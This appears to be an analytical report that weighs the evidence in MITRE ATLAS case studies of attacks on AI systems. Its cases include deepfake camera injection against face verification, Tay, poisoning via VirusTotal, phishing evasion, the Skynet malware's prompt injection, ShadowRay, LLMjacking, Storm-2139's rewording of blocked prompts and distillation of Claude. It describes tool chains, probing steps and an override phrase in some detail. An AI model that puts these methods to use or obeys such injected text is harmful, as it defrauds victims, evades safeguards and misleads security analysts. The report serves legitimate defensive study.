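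ATLAS labels the case an "incident", but it is weak evidence that anyone completed such a fraud. The summary presents the procedure as a way a criminal "could use" the service. The steps then switch to the past tense, so a reader who saw only the procedure could easily take it for the record of an actual theft. In these steps, the "bad actor" paid for the tool, passed the verification and caused the victim financial harm, but the case study names no exchange, victim or sum of money.

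The sale of ProKYC lets buyers attempt the fraud without assembling the software themselves, and it suggests that the sellers expected enough demand to make a business of it. But sellers of criminal tools have a reason to exaggerate how well their products work. The ATLAS record gives no customer numbers or success rate, so it does not establish how well ProKYC worked against the checks that exchanges were using.

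### iProov's live face swap

The Shanghai gang used prepared clips, which only work if they match the movements the check requires. If the user must look left, then up, then left again, the attacker needs a clip of exactly that sequence. In CS0033, iProov's red team avoided this limitation by changing the face in a live video.

The team gathered a victim's details and face images and registered an account with a financial app. One member could then sit in front of a computer camera while three readily available programs did the work:

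- Faceswap, a desktop program, put the victim's face on the video in real time.
- Open Broadcaster Software, which many people use for streaming, sent the video over the network.
- An Android app called Virtual Camera: Live Assist substituted this video for the phone's own camera feed.

Because the swapped face follows the operator's movements, the operator can make whatever movements the check requires. According to ATLAS, the attack passed both active and passive liveness checks. It also worked on a genuine phone that was not "rooted", meaning that nobody had removed the operating system's usual restrictions. The Shanghai gang had needed phones with customized versions of Android. An app can try to detect and refuse such phones, but that defense would not have been enough against iProov's team.

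The exercise is limited as evidence. ATLAS gives no outside reference, success rate or number of attempts, and does not name the financial app. iProov has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a competing way to verify faces. The team stopped after logging in as the victim, so the financial harm in the last step is only potential.

### How much skill the attacks took

| Case | What was false | What the attacker needed | Evidence that it worked |
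|---|---|---|---|
| CS0004, Shanghai | The video | Bought portraits, an animation app and modified phones | Prosecutors' account and a suspect's statement |
| CS0017, ID.me | The license | Stolen details, forged licenses and a wig | Court documents and a prison sentence |
| CS0034, ProKYC | The license and the video | Money to buy the tool | No specific fraud |
| CS0033, iProov | The video, altered live | Face images, two desktop programs and an Android app | The company's own test |

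Jaklitsch's fraud took the least knowledge of AI and has the best-documented losses. iProov's exercise was the most technically ambitious, but the team used existing programs and did not build its own model. None of the four records mentions a proxy model or an optimized pattern like the printed patch in MITRE's test of a face identification service.

Lan describes a test in which researchers at RealAI, a company with roots at Tsinghua University, used a single photograph to calculate a pattern for a pair of glasses. Wearing the glasses, they unlocked 19 models of smartphone in 15 minutes and got past more than ten financial and government apps. Zhang Xudong, a product manager at the company, told Lan that attackers at the time mainly targeted liveness checks, but that the threat from calculated patterns was growing. He worried that someone might release an open-source tool that made such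 attacks easy.

Easy-to-use tools did become available, but the ones in the later ATLAS cases make deepfakes, not patterns. A pattern only works once someone has found a weakness to exploit in a particular kind of face matcher. A good deepfake shows the face that the matcher is set to accept, so the same video can work against many products. The attacker mostly needs stolen identity data, which was cheap in every case where the price is known.

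### Defenses

The experts Lan interviewed proposed several defenses. Zhang recommended that apps refuse to run on phone emulators and that manufacturers support three-dimensional face recognition. Cao Liang, a security specialist at the Chinese technology company H3C, wanted manufacturers to build in a security module to stop software from bypassing the camera. Cao's proposal addresses injection most directly. If the server could confirm that a video came straight from the phone's sensor, the quality of a deepfake would matter much less. An attacker could still point the phone at a screen, but the older liveness checks are designed to detect that.

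None of this would have stopped Jaklitsch, who used a camera normally. To catch him at the first claim, ID.me would have needed a better test of the license or access to the photo that the issuing state had on file. Comparing applicants with each other could have caught him only once he had filed another claim.

Shanghai has kept the face check for company registration, but a new identity verification system replaced the older apps from 1 January 2024, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *关于启用新版登记注册身份验证系统的通告* (2024). One stated aim was to prevent registrations in other people's names, although the notice does not mention the Hongkou case. People who, for special reasons, cannot pass the online check may bring their identity documents in person or send a representative with notarized authorization.

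### Recent figures

There seem to be no official totals for camera-injection fraud in 2025 or 2026, but individual convictions give some idea of its scale. OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025), an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor, describes a man in Nanjing who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people. He used face-swapping software to pass a financial platform's facial recognition check, accessed 23 accounts and stole 15,996 yuan. He was sentenced to four and a half years in prison.

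That is about 700 yuan, or less than $100, per account. He had data on far more people than he stole from, so having someone's details was not enough to get their money. The summary leaves out what stopped him from stealing from the rest, and whether he injected the video or showed it to a camera.

The industry's figures are much more alarming. Lim (2025) reported in *Finance companies fight back against AI deepfakes* that more than 70% of new enrollment attempts at some firms were fake. The article features the head of risk management and cybersecurity at Ant International, a payments company, so the number is best treated as a vendor's figure. It applies to "some firms", which may be the worst affected, and includes attempts that the firms blocked. A fake enrollment could also involve a forged document or stolen details without any deepfake, so the figure cannot be used as a rate of camera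 injection.

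## Poisoning and evasion attempts found in the wild

Court records and prosecutors' accounts show who committed the Shanghai and California frauds and what they wanted. The evidence for four other ATLAS incidents is weaker, and it shows what someone did to an AI system but rarely who did it or why.

| Case | Evidence | Actor named in ATLAS | Known effect on the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS0009, Tay | Public tweets and Microsoft's apology | 4chan users | Offensive tweets, then a shutdown |
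| CS0002, VirusTotal | A batch of uploaded files | Unknown | None on any particular model |
| CS0032, phishing pages | One month of a detector's logs | Unknown | The detector was unsure about the pages |
| CS0043, Skynet | One malware sample | Unknown | None on the two models tested |

### Tay: learning or repeating

Microsoft designed the chatbot Tay to chat with 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States and released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016. In an apology, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the company said it had built in many filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay before the release.

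According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended Tay's account within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016) reports that Microsoft deleted as many as 96,000 tweets, but that is probably the number Tay posted.

On 25 March Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologized. He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" that had exploited a vulnerability, and admitted that Microsoft had made a critical oversight. PCWorld noted that he did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay had learned the phrases it repeated.

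MITRE ATLAS presents as fact the belief that Tay learned racist language from its users. According to its procedure, Tay used its conversations as training data, hostile users filled them with racist language through the "repeat after me" function, and Tay began to produce similar language unprompted in conversations with innocent users. The BBC's *Tay* likewise attributed the chatbot's views to "nurture, not nature".

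An offensive tweet could have come about in several ways, and only one of them is poisoning. In simplified form, a chatbot chooses its reply $y$ from a distribution

$$P(y \mid x, h;\, \theta)$$

where $x$ is the user's latest message, $h$ is the earlier conversation with that user, and $\theta$ is everything the system carries from one user to the next, such as its trained weights and any stored phrases. With "repeat after me", the offensive text is already in $x$. A user can also steer a conversation until an offensive reply fits, which changes only $h$. Poisoning means that hostile users change $\theta$, so that a stranger who sends a harmless message gets a worse reply than before.

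According to The Hacker News, some of the offensive tweets were repetitions and others were "organic", meaning that Tay had composed them. The repeat command can't explain the organic tweets, but they may still have been replies to hostile conversations, or have drawn on material already in the system before its release. To show poisoning, someone would need to compare Tay's replies to the same neutral messages before and after the attack, or examine Microsoft's records of what the system learned that day, but Microsoft's public explanation included neither the comparison nor the records.

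The tweets are a poor substitute for such a test. People shared the most shocking ones, and a few examples from 96,000 can't show whether the typical reply changed. Some may also not have been the model's unedited output. Wikipedia cites a Washington Post writer who noticed that Tay had given several users almost identical replies criticizing Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, and suspected that Microsoft's staff had begun to edit the tweets.

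Tay's website offers some support for the idea that Tay learned from users. International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the site as saying that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". But the same sentence says this would make the experience more personalized for the user. A system can do that by remembering each user separately, in which case one person's abuse would not affect anyone else.

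Microsoft said the manipulation of Tay was deliberate, and it did enough damage to end the experiment. It was plausibly poisoning in the strict sense, but this is unproven. Raff and colleagues also describe Tay as poisoned, but point out that ordinary people did it by hand, without using machine learning to find the weakness. It is also unclear who these people were. In 2020 MITRE called them average Twitter users, while the current record names users of 4chan, an anonymous message board.

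### VirusTotal: mutated ransomware

It isn't clear that the activity in CS0002, which ATLAS dates to 2020, had any effect, whereas Tay's users could see the effect of what they did. McAfee's threat researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which is malware used to lock a victim's files and demand payment. They found that someone had uploaded many samples of it to VirusTotal within a short time.

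The samples looked like copies of one program. Their text strings were equivalent, their code was between 74% and 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time, which is when a developer turned the source code into a program. The researchers found that someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's instructions to produce variants that, if it works properly, do the same thing as the original but look different to a scanner. Many of these variants were broken, and MITRE's 2020 account says that most would not run. Several antivirus vendors still began classifying them as the ransomware.

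The files could have distorted a detector as follows:

1. A security company collects new files from VirusTotal to train its model.
2. It labels them automatically, using the verdicts of existing antivirus products.
3. The variants enter the training data as hundreds or thousands of separate examples of the ransomware.
4. The model gives too much weight to whatever the variants have in common, such as leftover strings or the compile time.

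For example, if a company had 100 genuine samples of a ransomware family and added 900 variants of a single file, nine in ten of its examples would come from that file. The model might then miss real ransomware from the same family that lacked the file's features, or flag harmless programs that shared them.

MITRE claimed in 2020 that the variants "poisoned the dataset" that models use to identify this ransomware, but it named no company that trained on the files and no model that performed worse afterwards. A company could also have filtered out most of the variants fairly easily, using the same similarities that alerted McAfee's researchers to them.

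Whether the labels were wrong is also debatable. A broken copy of ransomware can't hurt anyone, but it came from ransomware, and blocking it does the user no harm. In most poisoning attacks the attacker supplies examples that teach the model something false, whereas here the main problem would have been too many examples of the same thing.

The number of files also matters, but neither version of the record includes it. A few thousand near-copies would be a tiny part of a training set as large as the one in Kaspersky's test. Carlini and colleagues showed in a test on LAION-400M that small amounts of poison can work, but they chose their pictures to suit one target. Nothing in the VirusTotal case indicates that the uploader wanted a model to misjudge a particular file.

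The uploads have several other possible explanations. VirusTotal shows which antivirus products detect a file, so a criminal might have been checking whether the variants could evade them. A student or researcher might have been trying out metame, or a company testing its competitors. Someone might also have wanted to waste analysts' time. The evidence fits all of these explanations about as well as it fits poisoning, and the ATLAS record does not link to an outside report that could provide more. It is therefore uncertain whether CS0002 involved a real adversary.

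### Phishing pages with altered logos

The criminals in CS0032 ran phishing sites, which imitate a well-known company's website to steal passwords. The case comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues. The team included academics and staff of Norton, Meta and the security company Robust Intelligence. They wanted to know whether criminals use the mathematical attacks common in the research literature, and first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" produced two results and "adversarial machine learning" six.

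They then turned to a commercial phishing detector. It combines several image classifiers, which look for things like a familiar logo, a resemblance to a known page or a login form, and gives each page a score. In simplified form, if $s$ is the score and $\tau$ is the threshold, the detector

$$\text{blocks the page if } s \geq \tau, \qquad \text{and also asks an analyst if } |s-\tau| < \varepsilon$$

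where $\varepsilon$ sets how close to the threshold a page has to be for the detector to count as uncertain. The analysts' answers help to improve the system.

The researchers limited their search to pages imitating the 40 websites that phishers targeted most in July 2022. The detector analyzed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and gave uncertain results for 9,174. Two of the researchers went through screenshots of these pages, looking for possible attempts to fool the model, and stopped when they had found 100, after viewing about 4,600 pages.

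Only about 2% of the uncertain pages examined seemed to be evasion attempts. The rest confused the detector for more ordinary reasons. Some showed a new logo missing from the training data, for example, and others imitated sites that often change their background, such as Netflix.

The 100 pages used these methods:

| Method | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
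| Cropped logo or page | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping forms, or a grid of images | 10 |
| Pattern in the background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Part of the page masked | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several methods. Six pages, for example, had neither a logo nor a company name. Blurring, stretching, cropping and masking make it harder for software to read the text in an image. Phishers have used such tricks for decades, since well before companies used neural networks to look for them.

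None of these methods requires access to the model or a calculation of how each pixel affects the score. The researchers concluded that the attackers had probably relied on simple guesses, unlike the testers who used gradients against malware detectors. They acknowledged that they could not prove this, because an image alone doesn't show how someone made it. In a February 2023 talk on the study, Apruzzese and colleagues answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

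It is also unclear how many of the 100 phishers were trying to evade a model. Someone who writes "Passwrd" on a login page is probably hiding the word from software, but a blurred logo could be a bad copy, and a missing one could be careless design. The researchers selected pages that looked like possible attacks and classified them by eye. The table is therefore better evidence of what the detector handles poorly than of what the phishers intended.

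A phishing page makes money only if it fools both the model and the person who is supposed to type in a password, so changes like these may also work against the attacker. A page without a logo is harder for the model to match with a brand, but it may be less convincing to the person. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) studied how people respond to phishing pages that evade detection.

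### What happened to the pages

According to MITRE ATLAS, the altered logos fooled the visual similarity model, but "the other components of the system successfully flagged the phishing websites". This would make the case an attempted evasion, consistent with its title, and a good argument for using several defenses together.

The study supports a weaker conclusion, that the attackers had "some degree of success". It reports that the detector's scores for the pages were uncertain and that the pages were passed to human analysts, but not which components recognized which pages. A page that scored just below the threshold could have stayed open to visitors until an analyst looked at it, and the study does not report how long that took or whether anyone had a password stolen in the meantime.

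ATLAS dates the incident to December 2022, which is when the study came out. The pages themselves are from July.

A more important limitation is that the sample includes only pages near the threshold. It leaves out the most successful evasions, which the detector confidently classified as harmless (a score below $\tau - \varepsilon$) and the analysts never received. If a few attackers had used much better methods, their pages would probably have been among those left out.

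### Why guessing may be enough

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* also contains other case studies, which help to explain why criminals might prefer simple methods.

At Facebook, a spammer has to get past four layers of defense. The first detects automated activity, the second detects fake or stolen accounts, and the third detects unusual behavior, such as posting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of neural network that researchers attack in most papers. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer caught it. This makes it difficult to train a proxy model, because the attacker can't collect reliable examples of the network's outputs, and the first layer is designed to stop anyone from sending large numbers of test posts.

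Another case study describes a contest in 2021, in which participants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely:

| Place | Queries to the detectors | When the team finished |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Day 42 |
| Second | 343 | Day 41 |
| Third | 608 | Day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | By day 42 |

The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, had considered copying the detectors, but this would have taken too many queries, so they relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. The third-place contestant, who worked alone, needed nearly twice as many queries but finished a month earlier. Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by counting queries, but Apruzzese and colleagues argue that this overlooks the attacker's time.

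The contest is only a rough guide to which methods criminals would choose, because its rules rewarded teams for using few queries, which discouraged model copying. An attacker who could query a detector freely might well choose an automated method like the fourth-place team's, which probably took less human effort.

In a similar contest for malware in 2020, the best detector stopped 77% of the altered files that participants submitted. The winning attackers got all of theirs past every detector, mainly by hiding the malware inside another program.

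Apruzzese and colleagues also reproduce a Twitter argument between researchers and staff of the antivirus company Sophos. Konstantin Berlin, the head of Sophos's AI team, argued that calculating an evasive change takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognizable mark on them. He bet that Sophos could block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale. Battista Biggio, a researcher in the field, replied that the published work was never meant to defeat a complete antivirus product, and that it had exposed real weaknesses in some kinds of model.

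Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that the two sides had different attackers in mind. Sophos worries about criminals who attack thousands of customers at once, while many research papers describe someone who attacks quietly and rarely. The phishing logs mostly record the first kind. They are good evidence that mass phishing in 2022 did not need sophisticated methods, but they provide little information about a spy who wants to get a single page past a single company's defenses.

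The research literature could not fill this gap at the time. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defenses published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 63% used images in their experiments, only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, and 20% tested a real system.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) repeats a finding from earlier work that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. It adds that attackers can't see inside such a detector or query it freely. That is a sensible point about software that runs within a company's network, but it doesn't apply to every security product. Skylight Cyber, for example, loaded Cylance's model from an ordinary customer's copy.

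### Skynet: a message to an AI analyst

Attackers use altered logos against image classifiers. By 2025 some malware analysts were also using language models, which can read a program's code and explain what it does. This made malware analysis vulnerable to prompt injection.

In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded malware named Skynet to VirusTotal. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a message inside the malware that told an AI model to forget its previous instructions, act as a calculator and answer "NO MALWARE DETECTED" if it understood. According to The Stack, the variable that held the message was named "fuckai".

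The attack could work only if the analyst's software passed the message to the model with the rest of the code and the model then followed it. Check Point Research tried the sample on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the message and continued analyzing the code. The researchers thought the attempt was probably not close to working, and that a successful one would need much more skill and precision.

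That test was small, covering only two models from one company in the researchers' own setup. A product that used a weaker model, or that searched the model's answer for a fixed phrase, might have behaved differently. The consequences could also be worse than a wrong verdict, because some analysis tools let the model run commands on the analyst's computer.

The rest of the program looked unfinished. It did the following:

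1. It stopped if it found a file named "skynet.bypass", or if it was running outside the computer's temporary folder.
2. It checked for signs of a virtual machine, which analysts use to run malware safely.
3. It read three files, including a private key for logging in to other computers.
4. It printed their contents on the screen, without sending them to anyone.
5. It installed Tor, a program for anonymous communication, and set up a connection that nothing in the malware used.

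Displaying stolen data on the victim's own screen doesn't help a criminal, but a developer might well do it while testing a program. The "skynet.bypass" file would also help the author avoid running the malware by accident. Check Point Research called the sample a possible component or proof of concept, and could only speculate about why the author had included the message. It might have been a serious attempt, curiosity or a personal statement.

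MITRE ATLAS classifies the case as an "incident" with an unknown "threat actor". But there is no known victim, and the person who uploaded the file may not have written it. "In the wild" here just means that the sample turned up on a public website. Its author could be a criminal, a hobbyist or a security researcher. A Check Point consultant told The Stack only that the sample was "definitely not at a nation-state level of sophistication".

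Check Point's *AI Evasion* calls Skynet the first documented malware to use prompt injection against AI detection, and in a press report in the AI Incident Database, research manager Eli Smadja called it the beginning of a new trend. Check Point sells security products, so it benefits from interest in new threats, but its reasoning is fair. When analysts began to run malware in virtual machines, malware writers developed hundreds of ways to detect them, and analysts' use of language models gives malware writers a similar incentive. But Skynet is a single failed prototype, which is not enough to show that criminals have adopted the technique.

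### Attacks that nobody noticed

In each of these cases, the attacker did something conspicuous. Tay's abusers worked in public. The VirusTotal files arrived in a burst with the same compile time, the detector gave the phishing pages inconclusive scores, and Skynet's author wrote the message in plain English. A more careful attacker could have uploaded the files over several months, tested a page until the detector rated it harmless with high confidence, or disguised the message as a programmer's note.

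Public records of attacks on AI systems therefore overrepresent clumsy attempts, so it is risky to conclude from them that real attackers are unsophisticated. But sophisticated attacks fail too, so if phishers had often used gradients in July 2022, some of their pages should have ended up near the detector's threshold, and the researchers would probably have seen subtle or strange distortions among the 4,600 images they checked. They reported mostly blurred, cropped and missing logos. This suggests that gradient attacks on that detector were rare, though a few could have gone unnoticed.

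Poisoning is less well documented. A poisoned model may behave normally until it receives the input the attacker chose, and by then the training data may have changed or disappeared. Raff and colleagues mention a 2022 survey of poisoning attacks that identified no real-life examples, and Carlini and colleagues found no malicious changes when they searched two image datasets. But few organizations seem to look for poisoning, and a search can find only the kinds of change that the searchers thought of.

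Better evidence would have to come from successful attacks. A security company could collect phishing pages that victims reported, pick out those its detector had allowed with high confidence, and study how they differ from the ones it caught. For poisoning, it could retrain a model without the suspicious files and compare the results. Apruzzese and colleagues have also called for forensic methods to determine whether someone used gradients to make an image. Without such methods, a defender can describe an altered logo in detail and still not know whether its maker knew about the model that misclassified it.

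## Theft of access, computing power and model outputs

In four ATLAS incidents, the attackers wanted to use an AI system rather than fool or change it. Large models need expensive hardware, and access to the best ones costs money or, in some countries, is not for sale, so an intruder can profit from a system that works as intended.

Each case relies mainly on one company's account. Oligo and Sysdig sell security software, while Microsoft and Anthropic reported abuse of their own services.

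| Case | The prize | Who observed it | What the observer could see | The observer's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS0023, ShadowRay | Computing power and stored secrets | Oligo | Exposed machines and traces of intruders | Sells application security |
| CS0030, LLMjacking | Access to paid language models | Sysdig | Cloud activity logs and the attackers' tools | Sells cloud security |
| CS0057, Storm-2139 | Images that the service prohibits | Microsoft | Use of its own service | Runs the service and sells security products |
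| CS0056, distillation | Claude's answers, as training data | Anthropic | Use of its own service | Competes with the accused companies |

### ShadowRay: a job interface without a login

Ray, an open-source framework maintained by the company Anyscale, spreads AI work across a group of computers called a cluster. Users send work to a cluster through the Jobs API, which is designed to run whatever code it receives but did not check who sent it. Ray's dashboard also accepts connections on all of a machine's network interfaces by default, so a cluster with no other protection can be open to the internet.

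An intruder could scan the internet for Ray dashboards and submit a job without a password or any knowledge of machine learning. Oligo Security reported in March 2024 that attackers had been doing this for at least seven months, and called it the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through flaws in AI infrastructure.

The evidence is stronger for some kinds of theft than for others. According to MITRE ATLAS, the researchers found cryptocurrency miners on vulnerable clusters, which is direct evidence that intruders used the computing power. They also found reverse shells, which let an outsider run commands on the machine. The machines held login keys, cloud account keys, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face and the payment company Stripe. Many also kept a command history, which could reveal more secrets.

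Anyone with a reverse shell could have copied the credentials and models, and some intruders probably did, but ATLAS does not document the theft of a particular model. It states only that attackers "could" collect both, and describes replacing a victim's models on Hugging Face as a further possibility.

The number of victims is also uncertain. Oligo wrote that hundreds of companies were exposed to attack through Ray, while VentureBeat reported that the flaw let attackers exploit the workloads of thousands. The *ShadowRay* entry in MITRE ATT&CK lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors. ATT&CK, unlike ATLAS, leaves out tests, so the entry means that MITRE considers this campaign real. However, the entry appears to rely on the same research and is not independent evidence of the attacks.

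The best-known figure in the case, nearly $1 billion, is the researchers' estimate of what the compromised machines were worth. It does not measure what the intruders earned or the owners lost, since the owners kept their machines. A better estimate of the loss would add up the rental price of the machines for the hours the intruders used them, the cost of cleaning up, and the cost of any misuse of the keys. Nobody seems to have published those numbers.

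Anyscale did not accept that the missing login was a flaw. Researchers had reported five vulnerabilities in Ray, and TechTarget says the company fixed four of them in version 2.8.1 but called the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, a feature. That vulnerability has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The Record quotes Anyscale as saying that Ray "is not intended for use outside of a strictly controlled network environment".

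Anyscale's position has some merit. A program built to run its users' code will always be dangerous if strangers can reach it, and keeping strangers off the network is normally the owner's job. But because Anyscale disputed the vulnerability, several databases left it out, and security scanners that relied on them didn't warn owners who had left their systems exposed. Oligo therefore called it a "shadow vulnerability". A login turned on by default would have protected these owners, whether or not its absence counted as a vulnerability.

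SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* describes a second campaign, which Oligo reported in November 2025. The attackers again installed cryptocurrency miners, this time with the help of code written by a language model. One wave delivered its programs through the code-sharing site GitLab and ended on 5 November, according to BeyondMachines. Another began using GitHub on 17 November and was still running when Oligo described it.

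BeyondMachines also reports that more than 230,000 Ray servers were open to the internet, up from a few thousand during the first campaign. This count includes all exposed servers, whether or not they were compromised, and some of the increase may reflect wider use of Ray. Still, the count suggests that the advice in Ray's documentation was not reaching many of the people who installed it.

Ray's users now seem to have another option, because the flaw's entry in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, links to Ray's documentation on token authentication and to Anyscale's announcement of a checking tool. Neither helps owners who do not know that their cluster is exposed.

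### LLMjacking: running up someone else's bill

The intruders in CS0030 did not need to control any AI hardware, because they had the keys to accounts that could rent it. Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, described the attack for Sysdig's threat research team. It went as follows:

1. The attackers broke into systems that ran a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites.
2. On these systems they found unprotected credentials for cloud accounts.
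3. They used a publicly available tool to test AI access keys in bulk and look up which models each account could use.
4. They checked whether the stolen credentials had permission to use the models, and whether the account recorded its prompts.
5. They set up a reverse proxy, a server that takes requests from customers and forwards them to the model under the stolen credentials.

In step 4, the attackers sent Amazon's Bedrock service requests that asked for a response of impossible length. The service returned an access-denied error if the credentials lacked permission and a different error if they had it. The model wrote nothing in either case, so the test was less conspicuous than a real conversation. Also to avoid notice, the attackers checked whether the account recorded prompts, since one that did not would keep little evidence of what the customers asked.

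The proxy is the main evidence of resale. It let the attackers sell access without handing over the keys, and Sysdig concluded that they probably wanted money. But the technical analysis relied on logs of cloud account activity, which record attempts to use a model but not who paid for access. Sysdig also mentioned another possible motive, extracting training data from the models.

The estimate of $46,000 a day is a worst case, not a bill that a victim received. Security Boulevard's *Novel LLMjacking Attacks Target Cloud-Based AI Models* (2024) explains that it assumes an attacker who uses Anthropic's Claude 2.x up to the quota in several regions at once. In simplified form, the calculation is

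$$\text{cost per day} = 1440\,p \sum_{r} q_r$$

where $p$ is the average price per token (a word or piece of a word), $q_r$ is the number of tokens per minute that the account may use in region $r$, and 1440 is the number of minutes in a day. The result depends on the quotas, not on anything the attackers did. A thief who wanted the access to last would have good reason to stay well below them. One who did reach the limits would also lock the account's owner out of the models.

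Sysdig later found that the attackers had become more active. At first they used models that the account's owner had already enabled. CyberInsider reports that they then began to enable models themselves, which put even companies that had never used a language model at risk. Sysdig's estimate of the potential cost rose to over $100,000 a day. Some of the users apparently wanted access to models that bans or sanctions denied them. ATLAS noted in April 2025 that the attacks were continuing, but the procedure in its case study still covers only the first report.

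Sysdig's article on the attack advertises the company's own detection rules, so readers have reason to be wary of its account of the threat's size. The existence of the trade is better supported, because Microsoft described a very similar one in court.

### Storm-2139: selling a way around the safeguards

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a group that sold illicit access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft's customers use OpenAI's models. Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* also calls this LLMjacking, but here the buyers wanted images that the service does not allow, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

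Microsoft divides the group into creators, who developed the tools, providers, who modified and supplied them, and users, who generated the images. The creators' main program, de3u, let users send prompts to the image model through a reverse proxy. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that members gained access with customers' credentials "scraped from public sources". This means some customers had left their keys where outsiders could find them. Unlike the attackers in CS0030, the group may not have had to break into the customers' own systems.

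The service's filters still applied to requests made with a working key, so the group also had to get prohibited requests past them. ATLAS describes a process of trial and error in which users reworded blocked prompts or described celebrities instead of naming them. According to ChannelE2E's *Microsoft Sues Hackers Over Alleged Use Of Breached Azure OpenAI Services*, the group also had software that helped it work out which phrases Microsoft and OpenAI were flagging. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) reported that the group sold its access with detailed instructions.

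Stolen accounts are useful for this kind of trial and error. Someone who repeatedly submits forbidden prompts from their own account is likely to lose it and may be identified. Here, the warnings would have pointed to the customer whose key had been stolen.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Sues Group for Creating Tools to Bypass Azure AI Security* (2025) reports allegations that three defendants created the technology, seven used it, and one of the ten controlled the stolen keys. Microsoft won a temporary restraining order, and the court unsealed the case in January 2025.

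In an amended complaint of 27 February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but did not name them publicly, according to Candid.Technology's *Microsoft starts naming miscreants in its AI service abuse lawsuits*. Microsoft (2025) sued under a federal racketeering statute and Virginia law against interfering with other people's property and business, and asked for damages and an injunction.

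There seems to be no public report of a final judgment. MITRE added the case to ATLAS in June 2026 and records only that Microsoft pursued civil action. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order before the defendants have answered, so the order is not a finding that they did what Microsoft alleges. This makes the evidence weaker than in the ID.me fraud, where the defendant went to prison. But Microsoft had direct access to records of how the group used its service, and a company takes more risk by making detailed accusations in court than in a blog post.

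### Distillation: learning from Claude's answers

Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. In its basic form, the developer collects prompts $x_i$ and the stronger model's answers $y_i$, then adjusts the weaker model's weights $\theta$ to make those answers more likely:

$$\min_{\theta}\; -\sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

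The researchers at Berkeley who copied three translation services used the same idea. It requires only black-box access.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of distilling Claude on a large scale. It reports over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | How Anthropic identified it |
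|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and rewording of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its published plans |

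MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1%. But the number of exchanges is only a rough guide to their value. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which could teach a model how to reach an answer as well as what to say. It also had Claude grade responses against a set of criteria, and such grades can be used to train a model without having it imitate Claude's text.

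Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell access. These services spread their traffic over many accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A single distillation prompt would have looked harmless, so Anthropic told the two apart mainly by looking for huge numbers of similar prompts about a few valuable skills.

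Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their platforms. It noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was under way, and MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's conclusions because it did not publish the metadata. Anthropic could also see only the requests and answers, so it had to infer how the companies used the answers and how much their models improved as a result.

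Anthropic has an interest in the matter, although it doesn't sell a product that prevents distillation. It competes with the companies it accused, and it supports US controls on the export of advanced chips. Anthropic argues in its report that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, because that progress depends partly on American models. This could be true, but the count of 16 million exchanges doesn't measure how much of the progress depends on those models.

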